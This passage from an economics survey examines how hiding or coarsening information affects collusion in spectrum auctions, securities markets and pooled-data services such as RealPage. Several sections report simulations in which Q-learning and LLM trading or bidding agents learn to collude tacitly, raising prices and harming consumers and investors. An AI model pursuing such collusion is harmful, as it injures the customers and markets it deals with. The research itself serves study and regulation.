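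Hiding bidders' names doesn't help if the cartel can collect payments from all its members, whoever wins, and it does little against large cartels whose members deal with each other in many markets. Names can also leak. The FCC tried to hide them in its first auction, but bidders worked them out by watching who went in and out of the bidding booths. Agents that collude tacitly don't pay each other, so the result about secret accounts matters less for them than the simpler point that they need a name or an account number to target a punishment.

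Secrecy also makes it easier for a corrupt auctioneer to favour a bidder. Marshall and Marx suggest automating the auction and publishing the results afterwards, so that outsiders can check them but bidders get less help colluding during the sale. This suits occasional sales of spectrum or oil leases better than online advertising, where the same programs meet in thousands of auctions a day and can use the results of one in the next. An auctioneer there still has to choose how long to delay publication.

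### What honest bidders lose, and when to show names

Bidders also have legitimate uses for each other's names and bids. According to the FCC's notice for its 2006 auction, phone companies had said they wanted to know who was likely to own neighbouring licences, because this affected whether they could arrange roaming agreements and which equipment would be available. Small companies said their investors felt safer when a large company was bidding similar amounts. Without that reassurance, small companies might bid too little for fear of the winner's curse, the tendency for an auction to be won by whoever most overestimates the item's value. Some licences would then go to companies that valued them less.

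Secrecy also makes it harder to assemble a package of licences. A company that holds three of the four licences it needs for a regional network has to judge whether it can still win the fourth, which depends on who else wants it and how much spectrum they can still bid for. Bajari and Yeo recount that before the 2008 auction, the phone company Alltel asked the FCC to publish at least how much spectrum each bidder remained eligible to buy, but the FCC kept that secret too.

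For the 2006 auction, the FCC had tried to get the benefits of both approaches by hiding bidders' names only if competition looked weak. Each company's advance deposit determined how much spectrum it could bid for. The FCC added up these amounts of spectrum, capping each company's amount at half of the spectrum on sale, and divided the sum by the spectrum on sale. If the ratio was 3 or more, it would publish names as usual. If it was lower, it would publish the amount of every bid, including losing bids, but not who had made it, so bidders could still judge what others thought the licences were worth.

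Experiments support basing the level of secrecy in an auction on how much competition there is. In Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's two-item laboratory auctions, pairs of bidders often divided the items at low prices, especially if they had played before. Groups of five showed no sign of doing so.

The ratio in 2006 was 3.04, so the FCC published the names. Bajari and Yeo nevertheless describe what looks like retaliation in that auction. T-Mobile held the high bid for Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile bid to recover Hawaii and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held since round 62. T-Mobile made no other bid for Columbia in the auction. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and never bid for Hawaii again. A ratio for the whole auction can hide that only two companies are competing for a particular licence, so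 a threshold would work better if the auctioneer calculated the ratio for each area.

Revenue doesn't show whether the benefits of anonymity outweighed its drawbacks. The anonymous auction of 2008 raised $1.28 per megahertz per person covered, compared with $0.54 in 2006. But the 2008 auction sold frequencies around 700 MHz, which are more valuable because their signals travel farther and pass through walls more easily, and the auction of 2000–01 raised $4.18 with all bidders' names public. Efficiency is even harder to assess because outsiders don't know how much each company valued each licence.

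The FCC has nevertheless continued to restrict information. For its 2014 auction, it limited disclosure to guard against anti-competitive bidding. For a later sale, it proposed to show bidders only each licence's price and the total demand for it after each round, according to *FCC Proposes 3.5 GHz Auction Procedures*, a law firm's summary. Its most recent auction, in June 2026, used an ascending clock format, in which the auctioneer announces prices and bidders say what they want to buy at those prices, so they have little opportunity to send messages through the amounts they bid. Seventeen bidders qualified, and the sale raised $3.57 billion in 72 rounds.

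### Learning bidders that need more information

The firms in these auctions coordinated deliberately. Programs that learn to bid by trial and error can end up bidding low because they have too little information, so secrecy may contribute to the problem.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learning agents that repeatedly bid for an item worth 1 to each of them. They could bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. The agents had no memory of past auctions, and after each one they saw only whether they had won and what they had earned. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid, they learned to bid 0.95, which is the competitive outcome. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the seller received only 0.24 on average. Both figures come from 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each.

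The low bids come from the kind of learning error that produces spontaneous coupling. In a first-price auction, it works roughly like this:

1. Both agents bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average.
2. One of them tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other keeps losing, experiments with other bids, and eventually settles on 0.35 as well.
3. Now they again win half the time each, but earn only 0.325, so the outdated value of 0.30 looks better to both.
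4. Before long, both return to 0.30.

In a second-price auction, an agent that outbids its rival pays the same however high it bids, so it has no reason to lower its bid again. In a first-price auction, it saves money by bidding only just above its rival, so the agents tend to return to similar low bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations, such as agents rarely finding a profitable higher bid by chance, and found that this one fitted best.

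Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether the agents bid low because they stopped exploring too soon. In the main experiment, each agent made only about 125 random bids, most of them early on. When two agents instead kept exploring throughout 100 million auctions, they still bid low most of the time.

The remedy was to tell each agent, after every auction, the lowest bid that would have won, as Google has done since it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019. The agents could then update the values they assign to all their bids at once. In the third step above, each agent would learn that a bid of 0.30 now earns nothing against a rival bidding 0.35, while 0.40 would earn 0.60. The value it assigns to bidding 0.30 would fall, and its bids would climb. In the simulations, bids reached about 0.90, where each agent earns 0.05 on average and would earn no more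 by outbidding the other with 0.95.

This is consistent with the case for anonymity, since the agents learned how much they needed to bid but not who had bid that amount. An auctioneer with many bidders can hide names and still report the lowest bid that would have won. But with only two bidders, that figure reveals the rival's exact bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that owners might then switch to agents that remember past bids and use them to collude. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that regulators should distinguish information that agents need to optimise from information that predictably helps them coordinate. The lowest bid that would have won can serve either purpose, depending on how the agents use it.

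Second-price auctions aren't a safe alternative for agents with memory, because such agents can take turns winning. The one whose turn it is bids 0.95, the other bids 0.05, and the winner pays 0.05. An agent could win out of turn only by matching the 0.95 bid and paying that much. With the bids in this experiment, Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas imply that agents can sustain turn-taking at any discount factor above 0.03 in a second-price auction, compared with 0.63 in a first-price one. No information restriction can prevent turn-taking between two bidders, since each always knows whether it has won.

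It is also unclear how well the remedy works for other agents. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that the low first-price revenue arose with specific, symmetric Q-learning agents. Fish and colleagues put pairs of LLM agents into the same first-price auction and told them the lowest winning bid after every round. They report that their findings about high prices extend to auctions, so this feedback may not be enough to make LLM agents compete.

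## Price steps, batched trading and late reports in securities markets

Securities markets also restrict information, though usually for reasons unrelated to collusion. Many shares and most bonds trade through dealers, also called market makers, who quote one price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell. The gap between the best quotes is the bid-ask spread. A customer who buys and immediately sells loses the spread, so a wider spread costs investors more. Exchanges also set a tick size, the smallest step between permitted prices, and a large tick is a form of coarsening.

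Besides affecting the spread, restrictions in these markets can impair price discovery, the process by which trading combines what many people know about a share into one price. Lenders, companies and savers rely on that price even if they never trade the share.

### Nasdaq's missing eighths

American shares used to trade in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest possible spread was 12.5 cents. On Nasdaq, several dealers competed in each stock, which should have kept spreads close to that minimum. But Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. If every dealer keeps to even eighths, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. Neither trading activity nor other variables thought to affect spreads explained the pattern.

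The coarse grid could have helped dealers in two ways. It offered a focal point, because a dealer could learn the rule "even eighths only" by watching the quotes, and the rule worked at any share price. It also made undercutting expensive. Suppose dealers bid $20 and ask $20.25 for a share worth $20.125. A dealer that lowers its ask by an eighth sells the share for what it is worth and earns nothing. With a one-cent tick, it could undercut the others by a cent and still keep 11.5 cents of its 12.5-cent profit per share.

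Nasdaq's quotes carried dealers' names, so anyone who broke the rule was easy to identify. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that this allowed other dealers to punish an undercutter by harassing it or refusing to trade with it. Dealers could also post quotes anonymously through electronic trading networks, and Simaan and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that odd ticks were more common there. This is some evidence in favour of anonymity, although dealers that already meant to undercut may have chosen to quote anonymously.

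National newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. Dealers in Amgen and some other stocks changed their quotes on the 27th, and dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) examined individual quotes for Apple and Microsoft and found that virtually all dealers adopted odd eighths in unison. Dealers' costs can hardly have changed overnight, so it looks more like they dropped a shared rule that had become risky to follow.

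*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* disputes this reading and instead blames preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer regardless of who has the best quote, so a dealer gains little by improving its own. Preference trading could explain wide spreads, but it is harder to reconcile with the sudden change in May 1994. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, notes that spreads were substantially larger when dealers avoided odd eighths, and discloses that investors suing the dealers had hired him as a consultant. According to the newsletter Capital Gains, the SEC later concluded that the dealers had colluded.

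In the FCC's auctions, by contrast, a coarse menu of bids hindered coordination. Firms could not practically encode messages in their bids, and they had no price to settle on because bidding on a licence continued as long as two firms wanted it.

### How small to make the tick

Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, studied how tick size affects learning programs that, unlike Nasdaq's human dealers, can't talk to each other. In their model, two dealers sell a share and each chooses a markup over the share's value, from one tick up to a maximum of 2. The lower offer usually gets the order, but not always, because a quote can reach the exchange late. The dealers never see each other's quotes and learn only from their own profits.

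In one version, a dealer with a markup of 1 beats a rival with a markup of 2 in 88 percent of cases. If the tick is 1, these are the only two choices. When both dealers choose 2, each makes half of the sales and earns 1 on average. A dealer who undercuts by choosing 1 makes 88 percent of the sales but earns only 0.88, so neither wants to undercut. If the tick is halved, a dealer can choose 1.5 while the rival stays at 2, win 73 percent of the sales and earn 1.10.

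Cartea and colleagues' formulas put the highest markup that neither dealer would gain by leaving at 2 with a tick of 1, 1.5 with a tick of 0.5, and 1.1 with a tick of 0.1. With no minimum step, the only such markup would be 1. A coarse grid can therefore make a high price a one-shot Nash equilibrium, which the dealers can sustain without monitoring or punishment. With a tick of 1, markups of 1 and 2 are both equilibria, and the dealers' starting points determine which one they reach. For one family of learning rules, about 76 percent of starting points led to the lower markup and the rest to the higher one.

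Across many versions of this market, reducing the tick towards 0.1 lowered the profit gain of most learning rules from 0.2–0.3 to about zero. The profit gain of Q-learning agents without memory fell less, from 0.3–0.4 to 0.2–0.3. These agents often got stuck, with one dealer at a markup of 2 earning 0.24 while its rival at 1 earned 0.88. The dealer at 2 could have earned 0.50 by matching its rival, but it had stopped learning about that option.

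Dealers also take longer to learn on a fine grid. Cartea and colleagues estimate that dealers who quote once every millisecond settle in about 33 minutes with a tick of 1 and in 8.5 trading days with a tick of 0.1. Customers may pay too much in the meantime, so the smallest possible tick isn't necessarily the best.

Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, prove a related result for dealers that quote both a buying and a selling price. Each dealer uses a no-internal-regret algorithm, which means that in the long run it could not have done better by consistently replacing one of its quotes with another. Under a further condition on how the asset's value is distributed, the dealers' average play approaches competitive quotes as the tick shrinks. The result assumes that every dealer uses such an algorithm, which an exchange can't easily check.

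Onger and Foscari also show why a wide spread isn't proof of collusion. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth anything from $95 to $105, and the customer knows its value but the dealers don't. The customer buys when the value is above the middle of the quotes and sells when it is below. The asset is therefore worth $102.50 on average when the dealers sell it and $97.50 when they buy it, so they break even by quoting those prices. If the range of values doubles, the competitive spread doubles from $5 to $10. A supervisor comparing spreads before and after a rule change has to allow for changes in volatility.

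Hiding dealers' quotes from each other may do little to prevent high spreads. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022) cites other work in which learning dealers reached high spreads without sharing price information, or without any memory.

In real markets, the effect of a smaller tick depends on how tightly the old one constrained dealers. *Tick Size Wars* describes European exchanges that cut their ticks and took business from exchanges that didn't. Trading costs fell, especially in stocks whose spreads the old tick had kept wide. Werner, Rindi and colleagues (2022) use a model, supported by Japanese and US data, to predict that smaller ticks narrow the spreads of heavily traded stocks but reduce the number of shares on offer at the best prices. In thinly traded stocks, smaller ticks make undercutting so easy that they discourage traders from posting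 quotes, and market quality gets worse.

Ticks can also be too small. In *When bigger is better*, Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec studied a cryptocurrency market where traders could jump ahead of a rival's quote at almost no cost. Raising the tick reduced undercutting, encouraged traders to offer more and lowered trading costs. *What Makes HFTs Tick?* finds that after a tick cut in another market, high-frequency traders profited from the more frequent price signals, often at slower traders' expense, and that the market contributed less to price discovery relative to the futures market.

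These studies measure trading costs, liquidity and price discovery. A fall in spreads doesn't by itself show that dealers have stopped colluding, because a smaller tick can also narrow spreads by letting dealers who were already competing use prices that the larger tick ruled out. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need evidence like that from Nasdaq, where dealers avoided prices they were allowed to quote.

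### Trading in batches

Most exchanges match each order as soon as it arrives, and traders see the quotes change immediately. A batch auction instead collects orders for a fixed interval without showing them, then fills as many as possible at a single price. *The high-frequency trading arms race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed frequent batch auctions to stop firms from spending heavily to react slightly faster than their rivals. Because traders can't respond to each other's orders within an interval, dealers should need less protection against faster traders who trade against outdated quotes, and spreads should narrow.

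It is less clear that batching would hinder collusion. If batches are a tenth of a second apart, a dealer that undercuts the others gets the extra business from only one batch before they can respond. In the delay formula, a tenth of a second is far too short to deter firms with any patience from colluding. The information the exchange publishes after each batch matters more. Alberta's hourly electricity auctions cleared in batches, but the report of past offers still let producers respond to each other.

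An exchange could hide who had undercut by publishing only the price and total volume of each batch. But releasing noisy information in batches can give patient colluders better evidence, as with the three-day indicators. The argument for batch auctions is about trading speed, so a supervisor who wants them for another purpose should first test them with agents known to collude.

### Late and capped reports of bond trades

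Dealers and their customers usually agree on bond prices in private, so others learn a price only if somebody publishes it. In the United States, dealers report corporate bond trades to a system called TRACE, which publishes the prices. For the largest trades, however, TRACE has long shown only that the size is above a cap, such as $5 million. European rules instead allow some large trades to be published late.

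Both rules protect a dealer that has just bought a large block of bonds and needs to resell it. If rivals knew the size of the block, they could lower their own bids before the dealer found buyers. Dealers would offer less for large blocks to cover this risk.

A cap does little to stop dealers from monitoring each other's prices, because it hides only the size of a trade. A delay also hides the price, but customers need it to judge whether a dealer's offer is fair. When TRACE began publishing trades in 2002, institutional investors' trading costs fell by about half in the bonds it covered, according to a 2006 study by Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman. Large dealers also lost market share. This suggests that dealers had profited from customers' ignorance, and that withholding reports could widen spreads even if it made collusion harder. But the study compares public reports with none,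 so it doesn't show what a short delay or a cap would do, and it doesn't measure collusion.

### AI traders that hold back

Besides the dealers, the investors who trade with them can also collude. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulate a market in which Q-learning agents know what an asset is worth and others don't. Each period brings a new asset that expires at the end of the period, much like an option on its last day. Its value varies around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Four groups trade it:

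- Two AI traders know the asset's value and choose how much to buy or sell.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random, for example because they need cash.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset, buying when its price is below 1 and selling when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the AI traders and noise traders, and sets a price that limits both its own unsold holdings and its pricing errors.

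When two AI traders buy the same asset, each one's purchases raise the price for both, so they can earn more if both buy less. Suppose the asset is worth 2 this period and there are many information-insensitive investors. By the model's formulas, two competing traders would push the price to about 1.67. A perfect cartel would place orders a quarter smaller, push the price only to 1.50 and earn 12.5 percent more, but the price would be further from the asset's true value.

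Each agent uses a discount factor of 0.95 and bases its decisions on the asset's current value and the last period's price and value. Knowing the last value lets it judge whether the last price moved too far, which could mean the other agent traded aggressively. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, stopping each run once no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, so a firm would have to train such agents in a simulated market. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often do this.

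With little noise trading, the average profit gain was about 0.75. To find out why, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order from the noise traders, which moved the price against the agents. An order equal to 0.25 percent of an agent's usual order didn't change what the agents did next. After an order of 2.5, 11.5 or 15 percent, both agents traded aggressively in the next period and somewhat aggressively in the one after that. Their response in the next period was about the same for all three sizes. This pattern matches a trigger strategy. When the agents could no longer see the last price, they didn't learn to punish and the profit gain fell to zero.

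With a lot of noise trading, the last price says little about what the other agent did, and trigger strategies fail. The agents still held back, because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning:

1. An agent places a large buy order, and the noise traders happen to buy as well. The price jumps and the agent loses heavily.
2. It sharply lowers the value it assigns to large orders and stops placing them, so it never finds out that this was bad luck.
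3. If the noise traders had happened to sell, the agent would have made a large profit and overrated large orders. But it would then have kept placing them until ordinary results corrected the mistake.
4. Bad luck therefore has a lasting effect and good luck doesn't. Large orders are the most exposed to luck, so both agents end up placing smaller ones.

When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a period in this noisy market, it earned more at the other's expense. The other agent didn't respond, and the first went back to its old strategy.

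The following results are for two agents in a market with many information-insensitive investors. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. For comparison, a competing agent would order about 167 units if the asset were worth 1 more than average.

| | Noise level 0.1 | Noise level 100 |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the agents from trading aggressively | Fear of punishment (a trigger strategy) | A learning error (over-pruning) |
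| Average profit per agent | About 54 | About 54 |
| Losses of information-insensitive investors | About 108 | About 88 |
| Losses of noise traders | Close to zero | About 20 |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of making the agents less patient | Less collusion | Hardly any |

Adding agents reduced the profit gain in both markets, although with little noise this happened only once there were four or more. When there were few information-insensitive investors, over-pruning was the cause at every noise level. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives, so informed traders must trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. The price therefore contains too little of their information for them to monitor each other.

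Both mechanisms made prices less informative and left them further from the asset's value. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of informed traders' orders divided by the variance of noise traders' orders. At a profit gain of 0.75, the model's formulas imply that the example's price would settle at about 1.58 instead of 1.67. Compared with competition, the agents' profits would be about 10 percent higher, but the pricing error would be 25 percent larger and informativeness about 23 percent lower. A supervisor who looked only at profits would underestimate the harm to price discovery.

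Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the agents have no agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires punishment. The dispute matters for the law, but investors lose money and prices become less accurate either way.

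### When more noise helps the agents

As noise trading increased, the profit gain first fell and then rose again. Trigger strategies explained almost all of the collusion at noise levels below about 3, and over-pruning explained almost all of it above about 20. A supervisor who kept adding noise to break up trigger strategies could therefore push the agents into over-pruning. At a noise level of 100, a thousand times the starting level, the agents earned about as much as they had at the start. Collusion was weakest at a level in between, but it didn't disappear there, and a supervisor of a real market wouldn't know what that level was.

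The type of noise matters, however, because over-pruning comes from random profits, and errors added only to a platform's report of the last price would not affect profits. In the quiet market, hiding that price completely reduced the profit gain to zero, and over-pruning did not replace punishment. Blurring the report might therefore work there too, though Dou and colleagues tested only complete removal. In a market that is already noisy, neither hiding nor blurring the last price would have much effect, because the agents hardly use it.

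Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity could stop punishment but worsen over-pruning. Their own removal test shows that this doesn't always happen, since removing the last price limits memory. The risk is probably greatest where profits are already random. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, making the agents forget old results faster increased over-pruning. An agent that gives more weight to older results is less likely to reject a strategy after one bad loss, so in a noisy market a supervisor would do better to examine how the agents learn.

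Owners may have little reason to fix the problem themselves. In another experiment with that version, the agents could choose how quickly to forget. They often settled on less accurate learning, even though one agent could have earned more by switching to a better method while the other kept its own. If both had switched, they would have competed away most of their profits.

An exchange can't easily hide the last price, even where doing so would work. Other investors use that price to decide what to pay, and anyone who trades learns at least the price of their own trade. An exchange could delay the public report or publish prices in broader steps, but that would also withhold the same information from the investors it wants to protect.

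## Minimum group sizes for shared data

In many markets, sellers keep their actual prices private. An advertised rent may leave out a free month, and a meat processor may charge each supermarket chain a different price. Competitors often learn about each other through a company that collects their figures and sends back pooled results. An aggregation minimum, the smallest number of contributors a figure may cover, limits how much detail they get.

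### How pooled data reach competitors

Some of these companies run surveys. Agri Stats collected data from the largest US meat processors, standardized it and sent the processors detailed reports on prices, margins, inventories and operations. The Justice Department alleges that this raised the prices of chicken, pork and turkey and reduced output. Restaurants, grocery stores and other buyers had no access to the data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

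Others sell shared pricing software, which returns a recommended price instead of a statistic. The best-documented case is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents. According to the amended complaint in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), landlords using either of its two main programs agreed to share data that RealPage updated every night. The data covered each apartment's rent after discounts, the length and status of its lease, and how many people had visited the property or applied. RealPage combined the data from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents to all of them. It also made thousands of phone calls a month to collect more. It claimed to landlords that access to this data would help them outperform competing properties by 2 to 7 percent.

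A minimum group size for published averages works better for surveys than for shared software, because it limits what landlords can learn from a survey but not what data the software can use. The software has rivals' figures lease by lease and can change its recommendation to a landlord when a single rival changes its rent, even if the landlord never sees that rival's figures.

### The former safety zone

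The best-known aggregation minimum comes from US antitrust policy on health care. From the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages among health-care providers if it met these conditions:

- An outside party ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- Each published statistic covered at least five contributors.
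- No contributor accounted for more than 25 percent of a statistic.
- Nobody could work out an individual contributor's figures from the results.

Companies in other industries adopted the same test. A survey outside this safety zone wasn't necessarily illegal, but it didn't have the policy's assurance. The Justice Department considered the policy too permissive about sharing information and withdrew it in February 2023. The FTC withdrew it in July.

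In December 2024, the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that those guidelines also contained safety zones. In February 2026 the agencies invited comments on possible new guidance, and the FTC named algorithmic pricing and data sharing as possible topics. They had released no draft at that point, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a law firm's summary, so companies that pooled data had no official number of contributors to aim for.

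### What a larger group hides

Suppose that n landlords each report one rent and a survey publishes the average. Each rent varies for ordinary reasons, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of $60. One landlord then cuts its rent by $200. The average falls by 200/n dollars, while its ordinary variation is 60/√n dollars. Measured in standard deviations, the fall is

(200/n) ÷ (60/√n) = 3.33/√n.

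In the table below, the other landlords take an average as a sign that someone has cut rent if it is at least one standard deviation below normal. Averages fall that low in 16 percent of reports even when nobody has cut rent.

| Landlords | Fall in the average | Ordinary variation in the average | Fall in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm after the cut | Reports needed for a fall of 3 standard deviations |
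|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40 | $27 | 1.5 | 69% | About 4 |
| 10 | $20 | $19 | 1.1 | 52% | About 8 |
| 20 | $10 | $13 | 0.75 | 40% | About 16 |
| 50 | $4 | $8 | 0.47 | 30% | About 41 |

Detectability falls only with the square root of group size, so the group has to be four times as large to make a cut half as visible. There is no sharp drop at five members. With 20 landlords, an alarm is still two and a half times as likely after a cut as without one.

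Repeated reports undo the protection, as the last column shows. If the ordinary variation is independent from one report to the next, averaging k reports makes a lasting cut √k times as visible. Four reports on 20 landlords therefore make a cut as visible as one report on five. An agent receiving a new average every night would need about 16 nights to detect a cut of three standard deviations among 20 landlords. The safety zone set a minimum age for the data but didn't limit how often a survey could appear. Cuts are even easier to spot where the differences between landlords are permanent, for example because one building is always more expensive, since comparing each average with the previous one cancels those differences out.

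The 25 percent cap deals with unequal contributors. Suppose the survey weights each landlord's rent by its number of apartments, and one landlord has 80 percent of them. If that landlord cut its rent by $200, the average would fall by $160, and everybody would know who was responsible. Under the cap, a $200 cut by any one landlord can lower the average by at most $50.

No minimum group size can guarantee protection if members share their own figures with each other. Suppose five landlords are told that their average rent is $1,960, and four of them find out that they each charge $2,000. The five rents add up to $9,800, so the fifth landlord must be charging $9,800 − $8,000 = $1,800. The same subtraction works for 19 landlords out of 20. If only 15 of the 20 pool their figures, they learn the average of the other five, so a landlord's rent is hidden only among those who aren't pooling.

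Agents that don't communicate can't pool their figures in this way, but one company may control several contributors. The Justice Department describes local rental markets in which a few large landlords manage buildings with different owners. A survey of 20 buildings in such a market might cover only four or five companies that set rents. An aggregation minimum should therefore count whoever sets the prices, and treat agents under common control as one contributor.

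Overlapping reports can reveal a contributor's figure even if contributors share nothing with each other. Suppose one report gives an average rent of $2,000 for five buildings, and another gives $1,980 for those five plus a sixth. The sixth building's rent must be 6 × 1,980 − 5 × 2,000 = $1,880, although both reports meet the five-contributor minimum. To prevent this, the company running the survey has to check each new report against all the earlier ones, or add noise to the averages.

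In May 2026 the government proposed a settlement with Agri Stats that is meant to make such calculations harder. It bans the company's reports on sales prices. In its other reports, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), the company may not reveal which processors a figure covers or how many. Processors need the number of contributors to do the subtraction, though they can probably guess it in an industry with few large processors. The settlement also stops Agri Stats from sharing most production, cost and labour data on individual plants with competing processors.

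### The RealPage settlement

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, the *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), sets no minimum group size. It limits what RealPage may do with nonpublic data from other owners' buildings, and it distinguishes between live use, when the software calculates a rent for a particular apartment, and training, when its models learn from past data how renters behave.

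| Use of other owners' nonpublic data | Rule |
|---|---|
| Live pricing | Banned, with two exceptions |
| Showing the data to landlords through the software | Banned "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", except for some old survey data |
| Training | Only data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Rents in training data | Only for the model that predicts whether tenants will renew once the landlord has approved an offer |
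| Geographic detail in training | Nothing finer than nationwide, except that three existing models may use statewide detail |
| New surveys for pricing | Banned |

One exception for live pricing applies to new buildings. If a building has less than two years of its own data and its owner has no comparable building to draw on, RealPage may borrow data from another owner's building outside the new building's metropolitan area. It may not use the same borrowed data for competing owners in the same area. The other exception covers survey data collected up to September 30, 2024.

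The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains these choices. Twelve months is the most common lease length, and only about 7 percent of leases are longer. The settlement assumes that leases have ended if the data come from a copy of a database that is at least 16 months old. It allows the three existing models to use statewide detail because states tend to be larger than the local markets in the complaint. The department stresses that such limits depend on the industry and the facts of the case, so the 12-month limit doesn't automatically apply to other markets. The Agri Stats settlement, for example, requires data to be only 45 days old on average.

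According to the delay formula, patient landlords could punish each other using year-old evidence. The settlement makes this difficult in other ways, because landlords can't see the data and a model with only statewide detail won't identify a building that cut its rent. The software can still learn from the training data how renters respond to higher rents, which is useful to landlords whether or not they collude.

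Under the settlement, RealPage may still use public information in live pricing, including advertised rents, discounts and vacancies, and anything a landlord would tell a person who reasonably claims to be looking for an apartment. The settlement covers software features that align landlords' prices and the exchange of private data. Agents could learn to collude from advertised rents alone, as Calvano and colleagues' agents did from past prices, without violating it.

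A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. The department may also inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four.

The parties filed the settlement in November 2025. It drew eight public comments, and in its response the government stood by the terms (Justice Department, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2026). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026), and a July filing describes the judgment as entered (Justice Department, 2026). RealPage didn't have to admit wrongdoing, and *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* (Law360) reports that a group of states is still pursuing its own claims.

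In a separate case in Tennessee, dozens of landlords agreed to pay renters $359.9 million. The court gave final approval in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). People who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025 can file claims until January 29, 2027, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

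Neither settlement establishes how much the pooled data raised rents, if at all. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and RealPage's lawyer said in *New limits for a rent algorithm* (2025) that the company's use of aggregated and anonymised data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

### When a cartel gains from knowing less

The case for an aggregation minimum assumes that colluding sellers want more information. The economists Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky questioned this in a 2018 paper showing that a cartel can sometimes earn more when its members know less. Better information about demand helps members choose a profitable price, but it also helps a member cheat. A seller that learns demand is unusually strong this month, for example, knows it is a good time to undercut the others.

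In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) ask what an intermediary would reveal to maximise the sellers' joint profit. In their main model, n sellers offer the same product, and the one with the lowest price gets all the customers. Everyone can see past prices, but only the intermediary knows how strong demand is in the current period.

A seller that undercuts takes the whole market once and then loses its share of all future profits. If the sellers expect to earn a joint profit of V per period, none of them will undercut as long as the joint profit at stake in the current period is no more than

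δV / ((1 − δ)(n − 1)).

This ceiling is the same whether demand is strong or weak, so the sellers reach it when demand is strong. If they know demand is strong, they have to lower their price until the profit from undercutting is small enough to resist. Economists have known since the 1980s that this can cause price wars in good times.

The intermediary can avoid the price war by hiding the exact level of demand whenever it is above a cutoff, and telling the sellers only that it is above. The sellers then charge the monopoly price for average demand above the cutoff, and none of them can tell when undercutting would be most profitable. If demand is below the cutoff, the intermediary reveals the exact level, and the sellers charge the monopoly price for that level. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no other way of publicly informing the sellers would earn them more.

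For example, suppose two sellers with no costs sell a total of s − p units at a price of p, where s is equally likely to be 80, 120 or 160. A monopolist would charge half of s, which is 40, 60 or 80. The table gives the prices colluding sellers would charge at a discount factor of 0.563. Consumer surplus is the most customers would have paid minus what they do pay.

| | Sellers know demand exactly | Sellers know only whether demand is weak | Sellers know only whether demand is strong | Sellers know nothing |
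|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price when demand is weak (80) | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Price when demand is medium (120) | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Price when demand is strong (160) | 30 | 70 | 29 | 60 |
| Average joint profit | 3,040 | 3,800 | 2,923 | 3,600 |
| Average consumer surplus | 3,675 | 2,033 | 3,840 | 2,333 |

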